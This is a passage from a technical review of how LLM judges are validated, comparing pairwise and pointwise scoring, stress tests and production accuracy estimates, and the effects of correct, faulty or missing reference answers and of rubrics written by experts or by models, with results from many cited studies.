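The hardest case is a judge validated on pairs and then used to give absolute scores, as GPT-4 was in MT-Bench. The evidence is mixed on whether pairwise validation overstates or understates the quality of those scores. Landesberg had GPT-5 assess 7,000 pairs of answers by both methods. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs when it scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. Direct comparison achieved 61.2% of the possible gain from choosing the better answer, against 21.1% for separate scores, so a pairwise study would have greatly overstated the quality of the scores. By contrast, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding irrelevant features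 that judges favor reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. Where writers might exploit such features, a pairwise study could understate the quality of the scores.

A pairwise result contains no information about the level of a judge's scores, so a team that needs absolute scores has to collect absolute labels. A judge that scores every answer two points too high will still pick the right winner in each pair, but if the pass mark is 7, it will also pass answers that deserve 5. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, likewise point out that when a judge reports a probability of correctness, rescaling the probabilities can make them much better or much worse without changing the ranking.

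### Stress tests and accuracy estimates

Some studies deliberately use unrepresentative material to find conditions in which a judge fails, not to estimate how often it will fail in production. Zhu made a set of test answers harder because judges had scored an earlier version almost perfectly, which left too few errors to study. This was sensible, but the resulting error rate depends on how hard Zhu made the answers.

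Estimating a judge's accuracy in deployment requires responses sampled from production, or at least test responses weighted by how common each kind is in production. Suppose a judge is correct on 60% of responses that contain a certain trick and 95% of all others. If the trick appears in 2% of traffic, overall accuracy is 94.3%. If attackers learn of the trick and it appears in 40% of traffic, accuracy falls to 81%. The stress test provides the 60% figure, but the trick's share of traffic has to be measured separately.

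Whether an experiment is a stress test or an accuracy estimate depends on how the judge will be used. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on the outputs of attacked models, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. The judges often performed close to chance, even those that scored high on ordinary validation data. For a judge used on an ordinary customer-service chatbot, this is a stress test. The result is much closer to an accuracy estimate for a judge used in a benchmark of how well models resist attacks, because that judge also scores the outputs of attacked models.

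Treating a stress test as an estimate of performance in deployment can lead a team to reject a good judge. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) examines the usual checks on pairwise judges, such as whether the verdict stays the same when the two texts are swapped and whether a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Pairs of nearly equal quality largely determine the results of these checks because judges are inconsistent about them, but mistakes on such pairs do little damage to an overall ranking. In a simulation and two collections of human-rated texts, the checks correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the ranking. A team that wants a judge to rank very different systems should test it on pairs that differ widely in quality.

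### How much has to match

On a strict reading of the five premises, every change of prompt, population or label creates a new validation problem. A proof by Afrin and Shihab supports this reading. It shows that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee well-calibrated probabilities in a new setting from old labels and unlabelled new data. Two settings can be identical except for their true labels, and any method must then be badly wrong about at least one of them. In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca and McCaffrey (2025) also argue that scoring by generative AI needs more validity evidence than older automatic scoring did, partly because it is less transparent.

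The opposing view is that validation results can plausibly transfer in part, and that fully matching deployment conditions costs too much. Landesberg and Narayan's conversion carried over to three of the four other systems, and the one it failed on was built to be bad. When Lin replaced the two most expensive judges on a panel with the two cheapest, the average score for an answer changed by only 1.9% of the maximum. A validation set also can't match live traffic exactly, because any labelled sample comes from the past.

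The strict position is right about guarantees, but most teams only need to notice when transfer has failed, and a modest number of new labels can often let them do so. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling a small sample for each new system or period and testing whether the average error of the estimates is zero. The team keeps its old calibration if the test passes, and otherwise recalibrates or stops making claims about absolute quality. The test can miss errors that cancel out, such as harshness towards one group of users and leniency towards another.

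Afrin and Shihab compared using new labels with a check that seems easier, measuring how much the tested model's accuracy differs between the old and new settings. This difference barely predicted whether the judge's calibration would carry over, and measuring it takes new labels anyway. Adjusting the judge's probabilities with just 16 labels from the new setting did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for an adjustment carried over from the old setting. Most of their judges were small models, and each test used only 24 responses, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

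When faults are rare, sixteen labels are too few to measure specificity well. Even with 50 bad responses, a specificity estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. If 5% of production responses are bad, a team would have to label about 1,000 random responses to find 50 bad ones.

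## Judging with, without and against a reference answer

If a validation study gives the judge reference answers, the judge may have an easier task there than in production, where questions seldom come with them. How much easier depends mainly on whether the judge could have answered the questions itself and whether the reference answers are right.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* reports one of the fullest experiments on how reference answers affect LLM judges. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose reference answers they had corrected. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unsure. A response with any wrong part counted as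 incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure.

Five of the models then acted as judges. Each graded the responses with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. Humans had already graded each judge's own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o's verdicts and the human labels.

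| GPT-4o's own answer | Grading | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pointwise | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Wrong | Pointwise | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Correct | Pairwise | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Wrong | Pairwise | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's pointwise verdicts on questions it had got wrong were barely better than chance unless it was given an expert's answer. Giving it its own wrong answer as a reference did not help. The other four judges had a kappa below 0.2 on such questions without a reference, and between 0.56 and 0.69 with an expert's. Over all questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with expert references, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them.

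In the table, GPT-4o with a reference has a higher kappa as a pointwise judge on questions it cannot answer (0.81) than on questions it can (0.59). This is probably because kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, which differs between the two groups, rather than because GPT-4o judges the first group better. The F1 score, which combines the share of passed responses that are correct with the share of correct responses that pass, is almost the same for both groups (0.84 and 0.86).

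Some of the agreement may also come from information that the judge and the graders shared. The graders saw the expert's answer too, and their guidelines told them to grade only against it, even if they noticed an error in it. They also had to fail a response that reached the right conclusion by steps that disagreed with the reference. A judge without the reference does not have the expert's steps, so it would contradict some of these labels even if it assessed the responses correctly. Nobody graded the responses without seeing the references, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from the benefit of having the right answer.

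### A test with computed answers

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. A program can compute the answers from a database of 45,441 device records, so the study needed no human labels. A question might ask for a median over many devices, or for the number of papers that meet some condition. Six systems, all using the same language model, answered every question. One had no access to the literature, four searched it in different ways, and one could also query the database. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct.

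Three judges graded the answers under three conditions. In the first, they had the computed answer and a rule for how close to it a response had to be. In the second, they had the material the system had retrieved, including any database queries and their results. In the third, they had only the question and the response.

| Judge | Material supplied | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Kappa | Reported accuracy (true value 20.4%) |
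|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.23 | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 32.5% |
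| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.25 | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 | 62.1% |

With the reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a Youden's J of 0.98. The labels came from the same reference and the same rule, so this result mainly shows that the model can compare a sentence with a number. The results without the reference are better evidence of how well it judges. Although it is a strong, recent model, its J fell to 0.58.

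The retrieved material hardly helped Claude. A judge that sees at most eight passages cannot check a median over hundreds of papers. Evidence helps when it contains the facts that decide the verdict. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges that differed widely in price check a set of claims with and without the source documents. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the sources and 0.775 to 0.795 with them.

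The solar-cell questions are close to a worst case for a judge without a reference. Hardly anyone could answer them from memory, and none of the three conditions let the judge query the whole database. On questions about trends over time or comparisons between materials, Claude's kappa was at most 0.09 without the reference and at least 0.90 with it. The drop should be smaller for ordinary factual questions.

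References also make judges agree more with each other. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the model answer from three LLM judges of the Thai bar essays, agreement among the judges fell from 0.77 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Withholding the official grading regulation instead lowered it to 0.57. A team should therefore not treat agreement within a panel that has model answers as evidence about a panel that has none. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, since judges that share a wrong reference would probably agree with each other too.

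### Tasks with many good answers

A reference answer for a calculation specifies what a correct response must contain, but a reference summary or piece of advice is only one of many good responses, so the judge has to identify which of the reference's features matter.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested references on tasks of this kind. Eleven open models chose the better response from each pair in five datasets covering instruction following, conversation and summarisation. The study measured how often they chose the response that people had preferred. GPT-4o wrote the references.

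| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt from an earlier benchmark | None | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | None | 73.7% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference inserted | GPT-4o's | 74.0% |
| Second earlier prompt with a reference inserted | GPT-4o's | 74.8% |
| Instructions to pick the response closer to the reference | GPT-4o's | 77.7% |
| Detailed instructions for using the reference | GPT-4o's | 79.1% |

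Adding a reference to the prompt helped little on its own. Most of the improvement came when the prompt also told the judge to check facts against the reference, treat it as an example of a successful response, and mark down material that goes beyond it. A validation study and a production judge can therefore both include a reference but differ significantly in their instructions for using it. For instance, OpenAI's and Microsoft's sample prompts contain quite different amounts of guidance on how to use the reference.

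The gains also varied widely around the average. Llama 3 8B improved from 60.1% with the plain prompt to 77.5% with a reference and detailed instructions, but 12.2 of those 17.4 points came from Shi and colleagues' better prompt without any reference. Llama 3.1 70B, initially the best judge, went from 85.2% to 85.9%. Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse with a reference (82.4%) than with the better prompt alone (83.3%). One explanation is that GPT-4o's answers gave the stronger judges little useful information. In a separate test on deliberately tricky pairs, human-edited references improved all the frontier judges that Shi and colleagues tried.

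The gains carried over to training, where the judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Shi and colleagues trained two small models on their own verdicts, made with and without references. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the model based on Llama 3 8B scored 73.1 with references and 67.5 without, and the one based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 70.0 and 65.1. An LLM judge also assigns AlpacaEval's scores, so this is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

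In other settings a correct reference makes the verdicts worse. Kumar and colleagues asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Giving the judge the original article greatly increased the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors. Also giving it a good reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated differences from the reference summary as mistakes, though two accurate summaries can easily select different facts. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference did help on questions with a single answer.

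A reference may not include every correct answer, even to a factual question. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judging 624 answers against references produced 66 overly strict judgments and 5 overly lenient ones. Most of the overly strict judgments occurred where the references were incomplete. Human annotators found that 26 answers marked wrong by the dataset's reference-based labels were factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges given retrieved facts gave average scores between 0.645 and 0.780.

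### References that contradict the judge

A strong judge would often favor a particular answer even without a reference, and *Judging Against the Reference* tests what happens when the reference conflicts with that answer. The researchers took questions from four question-answering datasets and gave each question a second, false reference. In a random swap, the false reference was the answer to another question and had the same type as the true one, such as a person for a person. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a wrong answer that might pass for a right one. GPT-4o then wrote a one-sentence response to match each reference, true or false.

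This gives four pairings of reference and response. In all four, the researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference in the prompt, even if that reference was false. Their main measure, the accuracy gap, is accuracy with the original references minus accuracy with the swapped ones. The table covers random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Reference | Response | Verdict that follows the reference | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
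|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Matches the true answer | PASS | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| True | Matches the false answer | FAIL | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| False | Matches the true answer | FAIL | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| False | Matches the false answer | PASS | 14.0% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the false ones. (The first figure is slightly higher than the table's rows imply, but the difference is too small to matter.) Nearly all of the drop came from the last pairing, in which the response repeats the reference, so checking that the two match is enough to grade it correctly. For example, the false reference for the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book* is Bing Russell. When prompted to reason first, the judge wrote that the response repeated the reference but that the right answer was Shere Khan, and it marked the response wrong.

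The accuracy gap seems to arise because the false reference conflicts with the answer the judge would have given. When the researchers chose false references that matched that answer, the gap almost disappeared. The gap was also smaller for plausible swaps than for random ones. For GPT-4o on SciQ, it was 22.0 points with plausible swaps and 48.7 with random ones. Mistakes in real answer keys are more likely to resemble the plausible swaps, so the random ones are best treated as a stress test.

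*Judging Against the Reference* concludes that more capable judges are no less vulnerable, based on comparisons between models of different sizes in the same family. For example, Qwen 2.5 32B had a larger gap than Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 3 30B had a larger gap than Qwen 3 4B. But GPT-5's accuracy on the same SciQ swaps fell by only 2.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim about capability. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B, which works through a problem before answering, is another exception, with a gap of 13.8 points compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

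Size alone did not narrow the gap, and reasoning did not always do so. The reasoning version of the 4B model still had a gap of 40.0 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened its gap on the random SciQ swaps from 48.7 points to 66.2, apparently because it used the extra text to explain why the reference was wrong. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference narrowed the gap to 34.1. Most likely, larger models trained to reason can follow a reference they disagree with, while the older judges often could not. GPT-4o's results may not apply to a current judge, but a team can check with little effort by swapping a few dozen references.

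### Faulty and outdated references

A judge should follow the reference when the reference is correct. Suppose a user asks who chairs a committee, and the chair changed last month. An up-to-date reference has the new name, but the judge's training data has the old one. A judge that relies on its training data will mark correct responses wrong. The judges in *Judging Against the Reference* had smaller gaps on questions about fast-changing facts than on questions about stable ones, which may mean that they follow the reference more readily where what they learned in training is least reliable.

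A judge that follows the reference answer will misgrade responses when the reference is wrong. One MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but the benchmark's reference, which GPT-4 wrote, contains a sign error and gives the area as 0, with the three points on a line. A judge that follows it will mark every correct response wrong. *No Free Labels* found that 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references it checked had errors in the final answer or the reasoning.

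References can also go out of date. If a benchmark's references date from 2023 and the judge's training data from 2026, the judge's own answer may be more accurate. In all these cases the reference conflicts with the judge's answer, and nothing else in the prompt shows which is right. To do better than always following one or the other, the judge has to check, by recalculating the area or looking up the committee. GPT-5's tendency to follow references, even false ones, is therefore an advantage only if a team maintains its references, and otherwise a risk.

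*No Free Labels* directly tests the effect of bad references. The researchers edited the experts' answers so that each reached a wrong conclusion in much the same style. They used only questions that GPT-4o could answer, so that they could also test its own answers as references once people had confirmed them as correct. Kappa for the five judges together was 0.69 with the experts' references, 0.61 with the confirmed GPT-4o references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong ones. References taken at random from other questions gave 0.50, so an irrelevant reference did much less harm than a subtly wrong one.

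Given the wrong references, the judges failed most of the correct responses. The prompt stated that the reference was always correct, but GPT-4o sometimes overruled it. In one case, it identified that the reference had mixed up the definitions of two retirement products, and it passed the response that had them right. None of the other judges did this.

The difference between the experts' references and the confirmed GPT-4o ones is within the margins of error, so whether a reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it. A team could therefore have a model draft its references and pay experts to check them, which is usually quicker than writing them. However, judges in the study were especially lenient towards their own wrong responses when the reference was their own answer.

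Wrong reference answers lower the scores of good models more than those of weaker ones. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's references are wrong and the judge follows them all. A model that answers 95% of the questions correctly will score about 85.5%, a loss of 9.5 points, while one that answers 50% correctly will score about 45%, a loss of 5. The gap between the two models therefore shrinks. As models improve, wrong references account for a growing share of their apparent errors.

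*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, along with the physicists' own solutions. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to have failed several problems that it had in fact solved. When the physicists rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

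No LLM judge caused these mistakes. Chandra and colleagues decided against using one because it could have introduced errors of its own, and used a program to compare numerical answers instead. An LLM judge that always followed the original references would have made the same mistakes as the program. A validation study would not have revealed them if its human graders had relied on the same references.

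In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks and attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. Most of the grader's errors came from two benchmarks with rule-based graders, which sometimes rejected a correct formula because it was written in a different form from the reference. On UGPhysics, whose grader includes an LLM judge, the physicists attributed 18 of 22 apparent errors to the question or reference, three to the grader and one to the model.

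After the corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. This somewhat overstates the effect of the repairs, because Ansari and colleagues also excluded flawed questions and kept only 116 of the original 202. Their result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed-matter problems, isolates that effect better, because they kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same LLM judge before and after. The score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, so most of the apparent failures came from the material supplied to the judge.

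### Which way the validation result is wrong

Validating a judge with reference answers usually overstates how often it will be right about a single response when used without them. The overstatement is modest for questions the judge can answer and severe for those it cannot. In *No Free Labels*, removing the references lowered GPT-4o's kappa from 0.59 to 0.46 on questions it could answer and from 0.81 to 0.16 on questions it could not. The overstatement on any fixed set of questions should shrink as models improve and can answer more of them. It may not shrink in production, because users and developers also give better models harder work.

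Some judges are too lenient without a reference, including the two Qwen judges in the solar-cell study and Lin's judges, which gave higher marks when they lost the official answers. Claude Opus 5.5 also accepted more bad answers without the reference, but the larger change was in how many good answers it rejected. Its specificity fell from 99.9% to 88.9%, while its sensitivity fell from 97.7% to 69.3%. A team that used it to decide which answers to release would have held back nearly a third of the good ones.

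The effect on a model's overall score is even harder to predict, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. With Claude's error rates, the score is too high if fewer than about 27% of the answers are correct, and too low if more are. In the solar-cell set, 20.4% of the answers were correct, which is close enough to 27% that the accuracy Claude reported, 23.0%, was only 2.6 percentage points too high.

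Even this calculation fails for individual systems, because the judge's error rates differ between them. The system that could query the database answered 52.6% of questions correctly, and the average error rates predict a reported score of about 42%. Claude reported 66.4%, because it passed 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that only searched text. Han, Zhou and Yuan also found that, without the reference answer, both Qwen judges gave the top rank to the system with no access to the literature, which had the lowest true accuracy of the six (4.2%).

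Validation studies can overstate how well a judge will perform in production. The main exception is a study whose reference answers are too narrow, because the judge may then fail good responses that it would pass in production.

If a team instead validates its judge without references and later supplies them, the study will usually understate the judge's accuracy, often by a lot. For tasks with many good responses, the benefit of references is smaller and depends on the instructions. Kumar and colleagues' result for news summaries suggests that references can lower accuracy.

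If enough references are wrong, a judge does better without them, and how many is enough depends on how well the judge does by itself. A judge that follows every reference will fail all the correct responses to questions with a wrong one. Under that assumption, and with Claude's figures from the solar-cell study, about 40% of the references would have to be wrong before the judge's J fell to its level without any. A judge that already had a J of 0.90 without references would lose the benefit of having them once about 8% were wrong. Strong judges on familiar questions therefore need the most accurate references, and on such questions a team might do better to supply no references than unchecked ones.

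A validation study without references cannot measure how many of the production references are wrong, so the team has to check a sample of them. One method that takes little work is to re-examine the references that contradict a strong model's answers, much as Chandra and colleagues did. This finds references that cause the judge to fail good responses. It misses references that make the same mistake as the model, which only a random sample would catch.

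## Judging with a rubric: who wrote it and how it is applied

A team that cannot write a reference answer for every live question can often still write a rubric, because general criteria also apply to new questions. It is therefore easier to use the same rubric in validation and production than to supply reference answers in both. But two judges that grade with a rubric may be doing quite different tasks.

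Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that a new kettle arrived broken. A general rubric might list accuracy, completeness and politeness as its criteria. A rubric written for this question might list whether the reply offers a refund and says that return postage is free. An expert in the shop's policies could write either rubric, and so could a language model that has seen only the question.

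Teams also differ in how they apply rubrics. The judge can read the whole rubric and give one grade, or it can give a verdict on each criterion, in a single call or in separate calls. Software then has to combine the verdicts, for example by adding up points or by failing a response that misses any criterion. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, lets a single rubric mix yes-or-no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories.

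### Checking one criterion

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduces RuVerBench, which tests judges on the narrowest version of the task, deciding whether one output meets one criterion. The outputs are research reports, averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and full records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400.

The researchers took their criteria from published benchmarks. They removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information without a date. Hired annotators and an internal group then independently labelled all 2,458 cases. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

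The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the 18 judges, averaged over four categories of criterion.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human groups, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

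The best judges roughly match the human groups, whose scores are slightly inflated because the final labels were based partly on their own labels. Newer models probably do better. However, rubrics used in production may contain the kind of ambiguous criteria that the researchers removed, so a judge could easily do worse there.

A judge's success on one kind of output is also weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Qwen3.5-9B was less than 7 points behind Gemini on reports but 15 points behind on coding records. Even the direction of a judge's errors can change. GPT-5.4 was too strict with coding agents, often treating optional conditions as required, but too lenient with research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning.

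The researchers also tested two additions to the prompt with six of the judges. A strict version told the judge to give a pass only when the criterion was explicitly and completely satisfied, and a flexible version told it to accept equivalent wording. On coding records, the strict version raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On reports, neither version changed any score by more than 4 points.

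The paper concludes that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, but it has little evidence for this. Kimi was the strongest of the six on coding records, and its score still changed a lot. The test used a fifth of the benchmark, which would include only about 29 unmet criteria from coding records, so one changed verdict could shift a score by about two points. Still, the same sentence helped one judge and hurt another, which is a good reason to run a paired test before making a judge's instructions stricter.

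### One criterion per call or many

Grading several criteria in one call saves money, and it had little effect on accuracy for RuVerBench's research reports. With four criteria per call, the six judges' scores changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On coding records, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. With five criteria, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4.

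The largest losses are probably exaggerated. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8% on all the coding records, so a loss of 35 points would make it worse than guessing. Still, a judge that has to find evidence for five criteria across a very long record plausibly does much worse than one looking for a single thing.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found little overall difference on shorter material between having LLMs judge each criterion separately and having them read the whole rubric and judge every criterion together. They tested three inexpensive LLM judges both ways on 5,003 response-criterion pairs from nine human-labeled sets. The study's main purpose was to compare these judges with "decision models", classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted answer.

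One of these, Jev, gives a fixed point of comparison. Jev was significantly more accurate than the judges working one criterion at a time in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. When the same judges read whole rubrics, the counts were 4 and 3. These counts are indirect evidence of how reading whole rubrics affects accuracy, since similar counts can hide gains for one judge and losses for another. The runs were eight days apart, and the providers could have updated the models in between. Reading whole rubrics cut costs by about 45% for two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

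The responses were much shorter than RuVerBench's coding records. The longest response in the seven sets with graded levels had 1,114 words. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also found little interference between criteria on short reports. Moving a criterion between shorter and longer lists of criteria changed 2.1% to 3.5% of its verdicts, while repeating an identical call changed up to 3.2%.

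Weak judges may do worse when criteria are grouped, even on short material. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, giving a three-billion-parameter judge all the criteria for a medical or scientific answer at once made it more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. A larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. Reordering a rubric could therefore change a small judge's verdicts.

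### Who wrote the criteria

Who writes a rubric can matter more than how the judge applies it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses. Judges then chose the better response under three conditions.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
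|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Some judges scored below the 50% expected from random choice because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap of 22 to 28 points between the judges' scores with their own rubrics and with human-written ones would almost certainly be smaller on ordinary pairs.

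The model-written rubrics often left out what mattered most to people. In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed 3% over one that asked.

Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues count these as hallucinations, which is a little harsh, because a criterion can be sensible without being on the annotators' list. Generating more rubrics did not help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two human criteria per question.

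Judges still made errors even when given good criteria. Some noted that a response failed a mandatory criterion and then chose it anyway for its better explanation.

Teams often plan to have experts write rubrics for a stored set of test questions and a model write them for live traffic. On this evidence, validating the judge with only the experts' rubrics could greatly overstate its accuracy in production, even if the judge model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

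### What individual criteria contribute

Pairwise accuracy does not show whether a bad rubric makes a judge too strict or too lenient. Asgari and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately. Their main test used security reports on 12 invented cloud systems, with flaws planted in some of the reports. A report passed only if it met every criterion. They repeated the experiment on two human-labelled datasets: RAGTruth, which tests whether responses are faithful to source passages, and SummEdits, which tests whether summaries are consistent with conversations.

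| Material | Rubric | Correct outputs passed | Flawed outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports | Six hand-written criteria | 95.8% | 100% |
| Security reports | Twelve model-written criteria | 4.2% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | None | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| RAGTruth | Ten model-written criteria | 41.2% | 95.0% |
| SummEdits | None | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| SummEdits | Ten model-written criteria | 76.7% | 83.6% |

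On the security reports, the model-written criteria often required things that were not part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Replacing the judge with either of two other models changed sensitivity by no more than about 4 points under either rubric. All three judges were Claude models, so judges from other companies might differ more.

Requiring a response to pass every criterion also compounds small errors. If each of ten criteria wrongly fails 5% of correct responses, and the errors are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct responses will pass. For another model-written rubric, allowing one failed criterion raised sensitivity from 5.6% to 69.4%, though it presumably let more flawed reports through. On RAGTruth, presenting the same ten criteria as a paragraph and asking for one overall verdict raised sensitivity from 41.2% to 75.0%.

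A general scale, by contrast, leaves much of the standard to the judge. When Asgari and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted only a 5 as a pass, the three Claude models passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar problem with essays by language learners. In the human labels, 36.3% of cases were in the top two levels, but no LLM judge put more than 4.2% there. Part of the gap may be due to rounding, because each human label was the raters' average rounded to the nearest level, with halves rounded up. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' rubric did not state, though this explanation is exploratory.

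To find out which criteria cause the errors, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed response equally among the criteria it failed, so if it failed F criteria, each receives a share of 1/F. This share equals the Shapley value from game theory. If the criteria are added to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict changes to FAIL when the first of the F failed criteria is added, and each of them is equally likely to be first.

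A criterion's credit is the sum of its shares from flawed responses, and its blame is the sum of its shares from correct ones. The 72 hand-written criteria for the 12 systems together received credit for 60 flawed reports and blame for one correct report. A set of 92 model-written criteria received blame for 34 of the 36 correct reports. A team can also look for any criterion that is the only one to catch some flaw, because deleting it would let a bad response through.

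This analysis needs correct responses as well as flawed ones. Teams often build validation sets by planting flaws, which can make an overly strict rubric look good. One rubric in the experiment passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. If 90% of the reports in a validation set were flawed, its accuracy would be 89%.

Asking a model to improve a rubric can make it worse. After Claude Opus reviewed the hand-written criteria four times, sensitivity fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mostly because the model added new demands. Showing the model 36 labelled reports raised a poor rubric's sensitivity from 5.6% to over 80%, and the rubric still caught everything it had caught before. The labels gave the model information about the intended standard that it could not get by rereading the criteria.

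### Verdicts that can be predicted from the rubric

A judge can agree well with human labels even when its verdicts depend little on the responses. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Qwen2.5-7B grade answers from four models using the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. They then trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. On held-out criteria, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50. A similar test on ResearchRubrics, a set of criteria for research questions, also gave results above chance.

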